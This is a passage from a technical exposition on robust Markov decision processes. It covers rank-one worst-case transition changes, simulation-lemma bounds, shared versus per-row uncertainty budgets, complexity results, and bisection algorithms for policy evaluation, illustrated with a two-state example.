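so v_b would equal γP_t^πv_b. But averaging the entries of a vector with probabilities can't increase its largest absolute value, and multiplying by γ then reduces it. Only the zero vector could satisfy the equation, and v_b is not zero unless b is.

The 2025 paper by Kumar and colleagues argues more briefly that the denominator must be positive because the return is finite. But finiteness only shows that the denominator isn't zero. Determining its sign also requires considering the path from P̂ to the new kernel.

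Without the validity constraint, the formula can give absurd answers. If an adversary ignores the constraint and lowers B's probability of returning to −0.02, the denominator is about 0.0008 and the formula gives a return of −9,800, although all rewards in the system are 0 or 1. At −0.03, the denominator is negative and the formula gives 201, twice the maximum possible return. Systems with long horizons are especially sensitive because a small step outside the valid range is enough to push the denominator through zero.

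### A ceiling on the loss

How bad could the loss be if one knew only the discount factor, the range of the rewards and the size of the change? Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every row may move by an L1 distance of up to β. For any two kernels, whatever the rank of their difference,

v − u = γ(I − γP^π)⁻¹(P̂^π − P^π)v.

By the one-row argument for separate budgets, no entry of (P̂^π − P^π)v can exceed β times the value spread, which is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) because all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The inverse matrix adds up these costs over all future steps, and its rows sum to 1/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most

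γβ / (2(1 − γ)²).

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with its square. One factor of the horizon arises because the adversary can redirect any step within it, and the other because a single redirected step can reduce all later rewards. An error in the rewards contributes only one factor, because it does not affect later steps. If every reward is too high by at most 0.05, the return is off by at most 5 when γ = 0.99, but misplacing 0.05 of probability at every step can change the return by far more.

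The return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so neither can the loss. With γ = 0.99, the formula exceeds this cap of 100 once β is above about 0.02. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to how the usual proof adds up errors. At every step it adds a new diversion error as if no probability had already been diverted, so the total diverted probability soon exceeds 1.

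Their own proof tracks the overlap between the distributions over states that the two kernels produce. A row that moves by β in the L1 norm still shares at least 1 − β/2 of its probability with the original. After t steps the two distributions therefore share at least (1 − β/2)^t, and only the part they don't share can cause a loss. Adding up the discounted differences gives

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − β/2)).

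| L1 radius β in every row | Simulation lemma, γ = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495, capped at 100 | 83.2 |

For small changes the two bounds nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the older one is the best linear approximation to theirs. They also show that a two-state system attains the new bound, so improving it would require further assumptions. In the nominal kernel, each state always transitions to itself, and the first gives a reward of 1 while the second gives 0. The adversary makes the first state transition to the second with probability β/2. If β is 0.1, the return drops from 100 to 16.8.

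That change affects one row, so it has rank one and the Sherman–Morrison formula applies. The numerator is 0.99 × 10 × 50 = 495, the same as the simulation lemma's figure. The denominator is 5.95, because the leak carries the system to a state where the adversary has nothing left to change. Dividing gives 83.2. The two bounds differ because of the same feedback that made the harm in the first row of the earlier table smaller than its numerator alone would give.

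In the original example, a radius of 0.1 in both rows reduced the return by 41.6, half the maximum. The system in that example usually returns from B after about ten steps, so the value spread is 4.2, whereas permanent states give a spread of 50. The ceiling is a realistic estimate only for systems in which mistakes are nearly irreversible.

The bound also limits the return lost by planning with an inaccurate kernel. If the best policy for that kernel is used in the real system, its return falls short of the best possible by at most twice the bound. The return calculated from the inaccurate kernel may be too high for the chosen policy by as much as the bound, and too low for the best policy by the same amount. With β = 0.001 in the table, the shortfall is at most 9.4 out of 100.

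### Rank and size

Lobel and Parr's bound covers changes of any rank, yet a rank-one change attains it. Rank limits the number of independent directions in which the rows move, but not how far they move or how many of them do. The entries of b can be large, and all of them can be nonzero. A change of high rank can also be almost harmless. If each row of a large kernel moves in its own direction by an L1 distance of 0.0001, the loss with γ = 0.99 is less than 0.5 out of a possible 100.

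Examples with two states can show how much return an adversary can take away, but not how a rank-one adversary differs from an unrestricted one. Changes to a row must sum to zero, so with two next states every row change is a multiple of (1, −1), and a rank-one adversary can move the rows in every direction an unrestricted one can. The two can differ only with three or more states, when the most harmful change would move different rows in different directions.

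## Proof for a shared budget: the same structure when states are coupled

When each row of the transition table has its own budget, at least one worst-case kernel moves all rows in the same direction. The proof of this result relied on the adversary being able to treat each state separately, which a shared budget, ‖P − P̂‖_p ≤ β, does not allow. Kumar and colleagues (2025) proved that a rank-one change can still do the greatest possible damage under a shared budget. Their proof is short because it reuses the result for separate budgets.

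### Why the earlier proof does not carry over

In the two-state system with γ = 0.99, state G gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and a shared L1 budget of 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from G to B in total. If the system starts in G, the adversary does best to use the whole budget on G's row, which lowers the return from 91.7 to 50.0. If the system starts in B, the adversary should instead make B absorbing, which lowers the return to 0, whereas using the budget on G's row would leave it at 45.4. No single kernel is worst for both starting states, so the adversary has no common value vector for optimising each row.

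Repeating the usual robust update would solve the wrong problem, because each update considers one state at a time and lets the adversary use the whole budget of 0.2 there. The return from G therefore comes out as 8.4. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result for uncertain rewards, which is that the update finds the robust value for the smallest set that contains the original one and gives each state a separate budget. The same reasoning applies to transitions.

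### A ball made of rectangular sets

For a vector b of non-negative radii, let U(b) be the set of kernels in which each row (s,a) lies within b(s,a) of its nominal row. This is a set with separate budgets. Kumar and colleagues show that the ball U with a shared budget β is the union of all such sets whose radii fit within the budget:

U = ⋃ U(b), over all b ≥ 0 with ‖b‖_p ≤ β.

For finite p, the p-th power of the norm of a table is the sum of the p-th powers of the norms of its rows:

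‖P − P̂‖_p^p = Σ_{s,a} ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖_p^p.

For any kernel P in the ball, let b(s,a) be the distance between row (s,a) of P and the same row of P̂. Then P belongs to U(b), and ‖b‖_p equals ‖P − P̂‖_p, which is at most β. Conversely, if P belongs to U(b) for some b with ‖b‖_p ≤ β, each row of P is within b(s,a) of the same row of P̂, so the sum of the p-th powers of these distances is at most β^p and P lies in the ball. For p = ∞, the same argument works with a maximum in place of the sum.

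With two rows that can each move along one line and p = 2, the ball is a disc and each U(b) is a rectangle inside it. The largest rectangles have their corners on the circle, and they range from tall and narrow to short and wide. (Kumar and colleagues describe a square and its rotated copies, but rotating a square would make one row's limit depend on the other row. The sides have to stay parallel to the axes, and only the proportions change.)

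The ball contains a worst kernel that is a rank-one change to P̂. The return is continuous on the ball, which is closed and bounded, so some kernel P* in the ball is worst. Let b* be the vector of distances between the rows of P* and those of P̂. By the theorem for separate budgets, U(b*) has a worst kernel of the form P̂ − b*kᵀ. This kernel is at least as bad for the policy as P*, because P* also belongs to U(b*). It also lies in the ball, so it can't be worse than P* and is therefore a worst kernel for the whole ball.

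This argument replaces a kernel with a rank-one change that moves each row by the same distance as the original kernel did. The budget only has to depend on how far each row moves, with all rows measured in the same norm. The argument would therefore also work if changes to well-observed rows used more of the budget, or if the adversary could change at most five rows. Kumar and colleagues mention another extension, to a finite union of balls, where the worst kernel is a rank-one change to the centre of one of the balls. All these results assume that the radii are too small to make any probability negative.

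### What the adversary optimises

The adversary now has to choose both the radii and the direction. Inserting a rank-one change into the return formula gives

J_U = J − γ max over b, k of [ ⟨d,b⟩⟨k,v⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩) ],

where b ≥ 0, ‖b‖_p ≤ β, ‖k‖_p ≤ 1 and the entries of k sum to zero. As before, ⟨d,b⟩ and v_b use the policy's average radius in each state.

The adversary still tries to steer the policy towards states of low value, which makes ⟨k,v⟩ large. Since it now chooses b as well, it also tries to make the policy pass through rows with large radii, which raises ⟨d,b⟩ and shrinks the denominator.

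These aims can conflict. In the two-state system, using budget on G's row sends the system to B, where the adversary has nothing left to change. Kumar and colleagues advise practitioners to picture an adversary that first pushes the agent into uncertain states and then uses this influence to lower the agent's rewards. This picture is helpful, but the two steps are not successive moves, because the adversary chooses one kernel at the start and never changes it.

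A derivative shows how the adversary divides the budget. Let x(s,a) be the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s under the worst kernel, and let u be the value function under that kernel. Raising b(s,a) slightly lowers the return by γx(s,a)⟨k,u⟩ per unit. Only x(s,a) differs between rows, so for p strictly between 1 and ∞ the best radii satisfy

b(s,a) = β (x(s,a) / ‖x‖_q)^(q−1).

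For p = 2, each row's radius is proportional to how often the policy uses that row. For p = 1, the whole budget goes to the most-used row. The two-state system is consistent with the p = 1 case. With the whole budget on G's row, the system makes slightly more discounted visits to G than to B (50.02 against 49.98). With the whole budget on B's row, it still visits G more, so the adversary would gain by moving the budget to G's row. The condition does not give b directly, because x depends on the kernel the adversary is seeking, and more than one b can satisfy the condition.

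### The max-min form

So far the policy has been fixed. In the dual form of ordinary planning, the decision-maker chooses how often to use each state-action pair instead of choosing a policy. The possible frequencies form a convex polytope and the return is linear in them, so linear programming can find the best policy.

Kumar and colleagues derive a counterpart for robust planning. Let D be a matrix with one row for each starting state and one column for each state-action pair, whose entries are the discounted expected numbers of uses under the nominal kernel. With R and b written as vectors over state-action pairs, the best robust return is

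max over D of min over b, k of [ μᵀDR − γ (μᵀDb)(kᵀDR) / (1 + γkᵀDb) ].

The ordinary dual needs only μᵀD, the frequencies from the actual starting distribution. Here the adversary can send the system to any state, so the frequencies from every starting state matter.

The matrices that policies can produce do not seem to form a convex set. Kumar and colleagues inferred this from ten million samples for a system with three states and two actions, and a smaller example proves that convexity can fail. The example has two states, each with one action that stays and one that switches to the other state, and γ = 0.9. We average the matrix for the policy that always stays with the matrix for the policy that always switches. In the averaged row for starting in the first state, all the actions taken in the second state are switches. In the row for starting in the second state, about 66 per cent of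 them are stays. A single policy would give the same proportions in both rows, so the average does not belong to the set.

Linear programming is therefore not available in its usual form, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how best to use the new form. The formula also covers only policies that depend only on the current state. This restriction matters when states share a budget. Wang and Si (2026) explain in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that the best policy may then have to use the history, because the adversary has committed to one kernel and past transitions are evidence of which one.

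### Rank and budget are different restrictions

A shared budget usually leads to a milder worst case than giving every row the full budget, and this is unrelated to the rank of the change. The table shows the worst valid kernels for the two-state system with start state G and the L1 norm. The direction is k = (½, −½) in every case.

| Limit on change | Radius used in G's row | Radius used in B's row | Return |
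|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 shared between the rows | 0.2 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 0.1 in each row | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 in each row | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

All three attacks are rank-one changes. The return drops to 8.4 in the last case because the adversary can both push the system into B quickly and trap it there. With a shared budget of 0.2, it has to choose between the two.

In the middle row of the table, each row of the transition matrix has a separate limit of 0.1. These limits give almost the same return as the shared budget because they allow the same total change. Separate limits of 0.2 are harsher because they allow twice as much total change. An analyst who replaces a shared budget with separate ones therefore has to decide whether to preserve the total change allowed or the largest change allowed in a single row.

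### The volume argument

Kumar and colleagues argue for shared budgets by comparing volumes. The smallest rectangular set containing the ball gives every row the full radius β. For p = 2, they prove that the ball's share of this set's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of state-action pairs grows, using a comparison between a sphere and the cube around it.

Volume does not measure lost return, although the volume claim is correct. For small β, the loss is γβκ_q(v)/(1 − γ) with the full radius in every row and γβκ_q(v)‖x‖_q with a shared budget, where x now holds the nominal frequencies. For p = 2, the ratio of the first loss to the second is at most the square root of the number of rows. The next table compares this ratio with the volumes for two-state systems.

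| State-action pairs | Ball's share of the enclosing volume | Largest possible ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10 |

A factor of ten in the loss is large but far smaller than 10⁷⁰, and it arises only if the policy uses all 100 pairs equally often. If nearly all the uses fall on one pair, the two losses are nearly equal, however much the volumes differ.

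The comparison also assumes that both sets use the same β, whereas an analyst would normally choose β so that the set contains the true kernel. In Gadot and colleagues' example with coupled errors, the ball needs a larger radius than the rectangular set to cover the true uncertainty, but when it does, it includes less outside the true uncertainty.

A shared budget is less cautious than separate limits about many moderate errors, and more cautious about one large error. Suppose that 100 rows each contain one uncertain number, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. To contain all the errors with 95 per cent probability, the ball defined by a shared budget needs a radius of about 11.2σ, while separate limits need only about 3.5σ each. If the return depends equally on all the rows, the worst loss is about three times larger under the separate limits. If it depends on a single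 row, the adversary can put the entire 11.2σ there, and the worst loss is about three times larger under the ball, even though the ball's volume is about 10¹⁹ times smaller than that of the region allowed by the separate limits.

### When errors are limited jointly

Some estimation methods do produce a joint limit. In Wang and Si's example, the kernel is estimated by maximum likelihood, and a standard confidence region puts a single quadratic constraint on the entire table. A large error in one row then leaves less room for errors in the others, as in the shared ball. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, add that the sets that best use limited data are often not rectangular.

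The theorem doesn't cover every such region. If the constraint only weights some rows more than others, for example because they have more observations, the replacement argument still works. But a likelihood-based region also weights each entry by its estimated probability, so rows with different estimated probabilities have different norms, and their worst directions may differ.

A shared ball is a poor fit for errors with a common cause. In an example from Wang and Si, patients' health transitions all depend on factors such as genetic background, so a large error in one row makes errors in related rows more likely. Under a shared ball, a larger error in one row leaves less of the budget for errors in the others.

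Kumar and colleagues also appeal to the idea that lightning does not strike twice, which gave an earlier model its name. In that model, as Grand-Clément describes it, the adversary may depart from the nominal kernel only a fixed number of times during a run, and the decision-maker can see how many departures remain. The shared ball instead limits how far the whole transition table can move from the nominal one. A change to a row applies on every visit, so in the two-state system a change to G's row takes effect each time the system is in G. The earlier model therefore supports limiting the adversary's total effort, but not using a shared ball to do it.

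### The easier case of uncertain rewards

Gadot and colleagues study a shared budget for the rewards, with known transitions. The adversary may choose any reward table R with ‖R − R₀‖_p ≤ α, where R₀ is the nominal table. Since the return is the sum of rewards weighted by the frequencies x(s,a), Hölder's inequality solves the adversary's problem at once. The worst rewards and the robust return are

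R(s,a) = R₀(s,a) − α (x(s,a) / ‖x‖_q)^(q−1) and J_U = J − α‖x‖_q.

The reductions in reward follow the same rule as the radii b above, but changing a reward doesn't change where the system goes. So x comes from the known kernel, and the formula gives the answer directly, with no direction to choose or feedback to correct for. The penalty ‖x‖_q is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly, so a robust policy avoids relying on a few state-action pairs.

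In the two-state system, a shared L1 budget of 0.2 for the rewards lowers the return from 91.7 to 73.3, because the adversary reduces the reward in G to 0.8. Separate budgets of 0.2 lower it only slightly more, to 71.7. When the adversary changed the transitions instead, the return was 50.0 with a shared budget and 8.4 with separate budgets. Lowering the reward in B has little effect on the return because the system is rarely there, but an adversary who controls the transitions can send the system to B and keep it there.

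Planning is also easier when only the rewards are uncertain. If the set of possible rewards is closed, bounded and convex, there is a best policy that depends only on the current state, and maximizing over policies and minimizing over rewards can be done in either order. Grand-Clément attributes this to the return being linear in the rewards, whereas it depends on the transitions through a matrix inverse. He also shows that the best policy may still depend on the starting state when the reward errors are coupled across states.

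## What can be computed efficiently, and what remains hard

A rank-one change has far fewer free parameters than a general one, but the worst rank-one change can still be hard to find. With separate budgets, existing methods could already find the worst kernel efficiently, and the rank-one form mainly makes them faster. With a shared budget, those methods fail, and how hard it is to find the worst rank-one change depends on the norm.

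### Faster gradients with separate budgets

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its action probabilities in the direction that raises the return fastest. For the robust return, this direction depends on the worst kernel P. If P is unique, the derivative of the robust return with respect to π(a|s) is d_P(s)Q_P(s,a). Here d_P(s) is the discounted number of visits to s under P, and Q_P(s,a) is the return under P from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.

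Finding P takes the most computation. The standard method repeats the robust update until the values settle, and the number of updates grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Each update requires solving a minimisation problem over S unknowns for every state-action pair or, if actions share a budget, over SA unknowns for every state. A general-purpose convex solver needs time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, so the time for one update grows roughly as SA × S³ = S⁴A in the first case and S × (SA)³ = S⁴A³ in the second.

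The penalty formula makes these minimisations unnecessary. The same value spread applies to every row, and the rest is the ordinary update, which takes on the order of S²A operations. Kumar and colleagues (2023) therefore give the complexity of a robust gradient as S²A log(1/ε), the same order as for an ordinary gradient.

| Method | Operations per update, up to a constant | With 100 states and 10 actions |
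|---|---|---|
| Rank-one formula | S²A | 10⁵ |
| Convex solver, budget for each pair | S⁴A | 10⁹ |
| Convex solver, budget for each state | S⁴A³ | 10¹¹ |

A general-purpose solver is a weak baseline, however. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) had already presented methods that compute robust updates for weighted L1 budgets in quasi-linear time, close to the time an ordinary update takes. These methods also keep all probabilities non-negative. For L1 budgets, the rank-one formula is simpler than the best earlier methods but not dramatically faster. Its advantage is larger for other norms, which may lack a comparable specialised routine.

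### Exact answers with valid probabilities

Repeating the robust update gives only an approximate answer. Several papers from 2026 keep the validity constraint and study when an algorithm can find the exact answer efficiently. Their most ambitious goal is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations depends on the numbers of states and actions but not on how many digits the probabilities have.

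For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and switching to better actions, runs in strongly polynomial time for some norms. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proved this for L∞ budgets, and Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, extended it to L1. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improved both bounds and added weighted L1 budgets and Wasserstein budgets, the latter being budgets where moving probability between distant states uses more of the budget. They also built a single linear program whose solutions give the best robust value and every optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The program covers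 any uncertainty set in which linear constraints limit each state-action pair separately.

It matters that the discount factor γ is fixed. Suilen and Pérez (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that an algorithm that is also polynomial when γ is part of the input would solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

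With other norms, the value spread involves roots, such as a square root for p = 2, and the return adds up such terms from many rows. Asadi and colleagues proved that, for any integer p above 1, deciding whether the robust value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots of integers reaches one. For square roots, the root-sum problem has been open since 1976, and nobody has even shown that it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The difficulty is that two unequal sums of roots can agree to a great many digits. This matters little in practice, because ten correct digits are easy to compute and no estimated kernel is that accurate.

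### Why coupled sets are hard in general

The robust update gives the right answer only if a single kernel can be worst in every state at once. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that choosing transition probabilities separately for each state, or for each state-action pair, gives the only structures that guarantee this for all rewards. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the update also works for some coupled sets, but for each of these there is an uncoupled set that gives policies the same robust returns.

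A shared ball belongs to neither group, since the update gave a return of 8.4 instead of 50.0 for the two-state system. The slides for *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) use a shared L1 ball as an example of a coupled set. This does not prove that such sets are intractable. Grand-Clément and colleagues say that other methods may work, and mention sets defined by norms as a candidate.

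Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem prove that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for coupled sets in general, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. They start from an integer programming problem that is itself NP-hard: given a matrix F, vectors g and c and a number ζ, decide whether there is a vector x of zeros and ones with Fx ≤ g and cᵀx ≤ ζ. They then turn this problem into the evaluation of a policy in a system with only one action.

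Each variable x_j becomes a number ξ_j between 0 and 1 that sets the transition probabilities in a few states. The uncertainty set contains the kernels for which Fξ ≤ g. A very large reward makes fractional values of ξ_j unattractive to the adversary, and the costs c enter through the rewards, so computing the worst return determines whether the integer program has a solution. Li and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore reach an error of ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). The best one can hope for is time polynomial in 1/ε.

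Kumar and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this proof doesn't cover a norm ball, because the reduction needs a constraint for each row of F and the ball has only one constraint for the whole table. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the ball is not a polyhedron. For p = 1, they say, the reduction could only encode integer programs whose single constraint is that x has at most g ones. These programs are easy to solve by placing the ones where c is most negative.

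The argument is correct, but the failure of one reduction does not show that a problem is tractable, because another reduction might work. An integer program with a single constraint can still be hard, since with unequal weights it can express the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Showing that shared balls are tractable requires an efficient algorithm.

Low rank doesn't guarantee efficient computation either, as an example in Grand-Clément's notes shows. In his uncertainty set, every row of the kernel is the same distribution p, which the adversary may choose freely. Rewards depend on both the current and the next state, and he sets them so that the expected reward per step is 1 − pᵀGp, where G is the adjacency matrix of a graph. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the smallest possible value is 1/ω, where ω is the size of the graph's largest clique. Finding ω is NP-hard, so evaluating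 the policy is also NP-hard. Grand-Clément calls this set "rank one" because all its rows share one factor, but any two of its kernels also differ by a rank-one matrix. The problem becomes easy if rewards don't depend on the next state.

### Methods for general coupled sets

Li and colleagues offer two ways to evaluate a policy when the set is convex but has no other helpful structure. The first follows the gradient of the adversary's objective and adds random noise at every step so it can escape local optima. With enough steps, its expected result comes as close to the worst case as desired, but the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

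The second method approximates the return linearly around the current kernel, finds the worst kernel under that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops within O(1/ε²) iterations, but its answer can be wrong by up to δ(2ε + ρ). ρ measures how much further the adversary can lower the linear approximation when each state gets its own budget, and δ measures how much visits to a state can differ between kernels. With separate budgets, ρ is zero and the method converges to the right answer.

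With a shared budget, ρ can be large. In the two-state system with a shared L1 budget of 0.2, ρ is already 6.9 at the nominal kernel, and δ then multiplies it. The guarantee also assumes that every state stays reachable from every other. This assumption fails in this system because the adversary can make state B absorbing.

### Bisection on the penalty

For a shared Lp ball, Kumar and colleagues search for the penalty λ* = J − J_U, the return that the adversary can take away. By the return formula, λ* is the largest value of

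γ⟨d,b⟩⟨k,v⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩)

over all permitted radius vectors b and directions k. Maximising this fraction is awkward, but testing a guess is simpler. Since the denominator is positive, the fraction exceeds a number λ exactly when

γ⟨d,b⟩⟨k,v⟩ − λγ⟨k,v_b⟩ > λ.

Let D again be the matrix of nominal visits from each starting state to each state-action pair. Then ⟨d,b⟩ = μᵀDb and v_b = Db, so the left-hand side equals kᵀM_λb, where M_λ = γ(vμᵀ − λI)D. Maximising over k turns this into a value spread, and maximising over b as well gives

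F(λ) = max over b of κ_q(M_λb).

The penalty exceeds λ if and only if F(λ) > λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the search runs as follows.

1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1/(1 − γ) for the penalty.
2. Let λ be the midpoint and compute F(λ).
3. If F(λ) > λ, make λ the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the new upper limit.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the limits are close enough.

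In the two-state system with a shared L1 budget of 0.2, starting in G, the first five guesses narrow the penalty to a short interval containing its true value, 41.7.

| Guess λ | F(λ) | Penalty lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.6 | 0 and 50 |
| 25 | 55.5 | 25 and 50 |
| 37.5 | 45.1 | 37.5 and 50 |
| 43.75 | 43.4 | 37.5 and 43.75 |
| 40.6 | 42.5 | 40.6 and 43.75 |

Each guess halves the interval, so 17 guesses bring the error below 0.001.

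The preprint contains two errors that could mislead anyone implementing its method. The lemma in the main text reverses the test, stating that F(λ) > λ when λ is above the penalty, but the algorithm and the proof in the appendix are correct. The preprint also computes the spread by subtracting the mean for every norm. This is correct for p = 2, but for other norms the best centre is usually not the mean. For the four values 9, 5, 4 and 2 and p = 1, subtracting the mean gives 4 instead of 3.5, which overstates the adversary's power.

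The bisection needs few guesses, so the running time depends mainly on how hard it is to compute F(λ), which requires choosing the adversary's b and k together to maximise kᵀM_λb. Kumar and colleagues note that problems of this form are NP-hard in general. They add that the norm balls might provide enough structure to avoid this difficulty, though whether they do depends on p.

### An L1 budget: try every row

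For p = 1, the permitted radius vectors have non-negative entries that sum to at most β. The corners of this set are the zero vector and the vectors that put the whole budget β on one state-action pair. Since κ_∞(M_λb) is convex in b, it reaches its maximum at a corner. Some worst kernel therefore changes only one row of the transition table.

The direction is just as simple. Once b is fixed, the loss is a ratio of two linear functions of k with a positive denominator, so it too is largest at a corner. The corners of the set of L1 directions take probability from one state i and give it to one state j. Let x(s,a) be the nominal discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and let D(i; s,a) be the same number when the system starts in i. Spending the whole budget on the row (s,a) to move probability from i to j then costs

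[γβ x(s,a)(v(i) − v(j))/2] / [1 + γβ(D(i; s,a) − D(j; s,a))/2].

An algorithm can try every combination and keep the largest loss. With 100 states and 10 actions there are 9.9 million combinations, and each takes a few operations once D is known, so the bisection is unnecessary. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the preprint, announces the first polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for shared L1 balls.

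The combination with the largest loss may not give a valid kernel, because if the nominal probability of i in that row is less than β/2, the adversary would have to make it negative. The formula then overstates the damage, and the worst valid kernel may spread the budget over several states or rows.

### An L2 budget: a largest singular value

For p = 2, computing F(λ) means maximising ‖Ab‖₂ subject to b ≥ 0 and ‖b‖₂ ≤ β, where A is M_λ with the mean of each column subtracted. Without the condition b ≥ 0, the maximum would be β times the largest singular value of A (the greatest factor by which A can stretch a vector), which standard software computes quickly. The condition makes the problem much harder for a general matrix.

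Kumar and colleagues use a heuristic that computes the eigenvectors of AᵀA and flips the sign of each, if necessary, so that its positive entries outweigh its negative ones. It then sets the negative entries to zero, rescales the result and picks the most promising candidate. Zeroing the negative entries keeps at least half of each eigenvector's squared length, so the squared objective is at least half of the true maximum, and F(λ) is at least about 71 per cent of its true value.

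This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the bisection can magnify the error. Suppose F(λ) = 6.93 + 0.83λ, as in the two-state system when the adversary may only change B's row. Solving F(λ) = λ gives a penalty of 41.4. If the heuristic returned only 71 per cent of F(λ) each time, the bisection would settle at 11.9. Such an underestimate is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is.

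A short argument that is absent from the preprint removes the condition b ≥ 0 altogether. Suppose that some entries of b are negative. The kernel P̂ − bkᵀ still has rows that sum to one, and its distance from P̂ is ‖b‖₂‖k‖₂, which is at most β. It therefore lies in the ball, so it can't be worse for the policy than the ball's worst kernel. But a non-negative b already produces a worst kernel, so allowing negative entries leaves the penalty λ* unchanged. It may change F(λ) for other values of λ, but not the answer to whether λ* exceeds λ. One can therefore use

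F(λ) = β × (largest singular value of A)

in the bisection, with no heuristic.

The argument requires a positive denominator for every b in the enlarged set. This holds if the radius is small enough for every kernel in the ball to be valid, which is the condition Kumar and colleagues already impose. Under this condition, evaluating a policy against a shared L2 ball takes polynomial time for any chosen precision. It also takes less computation than the heuristic. The matrix A has S rows and SA columns, so finding its largest singular value takes on the order of S³A operations, whereas finding all the eigenvectors of AᵀA takes on the order of S³A³.

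In the two-state system, every kernel in the L2 ball of radius 0.01 is valid. The bisection gives a penalty of 5.16, with radii of 0.0099 for G's row and 0.0015 for B's. The system makes 86.5 discounted visits to G and 13.5 to B under the resulting kernel. The radii are proportional to these visit counts, as required by the rule for dividing a shared L2 budget.

That rule also suggests why clipping may do little harm in practice. At the true penalty, the best radii are proportional to visits, which can't be negative, so nothing is clipped. Clipping can only cause errors while the guessed penalty is still some distance from the true one.

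### Other norms

For p = ∞, a shared budget is the same as giving every row an equal budget, so the methods for separate budgets apply. The inner step of the bisection looks hard for this norm too, so its apparent hardness doesn't imply that the whole problem is hard.

For the remaining norms (1 < p < ∞, p ≠ 2), Kumar and colleagues give neither an algorithm with a guarantee nor a proof of hardness. The argument about signs still holds, but the singular value is replaced by a norm of M_λ that standard linear algebra methods don't compute.

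For small radii one can at least bound the penalty. The earlier estimate for small β, which ignores the denominator, is

λ₀ = γβ‖x‖_qκ_q(v).

If γ⟨k,v_b⟩ always lies between −η and η for some η < 1, then the true penalty lies between λ₀/(1 + η) and λ₀/(1 − η). Since the entries of v_b lie between 0 and β/(1 − γ), we can take η = γβS^(1/q)/(2(1 − γ)). With 100 states, γ = 0.9, p = 3 and β = 0.001, η is about 0.097, so λ₀ is within about 11 per cent of the true penalty. If the radius β is ten times larger, η is about 0.97 and the upper bound is almost useless.

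### From evaluating a policy to improving it

Kumar and colleagues put the bisection inside a gradient loop. For the current policy, the inner loop finds an approximately worst kernel P̂ − bkᵀ. The outer loop takes a gradient step on the return under that kernel and projects the result back onto the set of valid policies. Their gradient formula uses only nominal quantities. It starts with the ordinary policy gradient and subtracts a term that discourages actions leading to rows with large radii, in proportion to the value spread. Two more terms account for how the adversary changes which states the policy visits.

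They conclude that the method finds a policy within ε of the best in O(ε⁻⁸) iterations. This bound uses a 2023 result by Wang, Ho and Petrik, whose outer loop needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps if the worst kernel at step n is accurate to within a multiple of γⁿ. The bisection needs on the order of n guesses to reach that accuracy, and summing n over ε⁻⁴ steps gives ε⁻⁸. For ε = 0.1, this is around 50 million guesses, excluding a constant. That constant includes the factor S²A³(S + A)², which is about 10¹¹ for 100 states and 10 actions.

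The accuracy requirement also cannot be met in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. With γ = 0.9, γⁿ drops below floating-point precision after about 350 steps, while ε = 0.1 requires 10,000. An implementation therefore has to stop tightening the tolerance at some point. The number of guesses then grows only like ε⁻⁴, but the theorem no longer covers the method.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier convergence proof, which assumes that each policy has only finitely many worst kernels. With separate budgets, this assumption generally fails for deterministic policies, since the rows for actions the policy never plays can change freely. Their own method for improving policies doesn't need the assumption and takes O(1/ε⁴) iterations. Each iteration includes an evaluation problem that is hard for general coupled sets, but the methods above could solve it for shared L1 and L2 balls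 with small radii.

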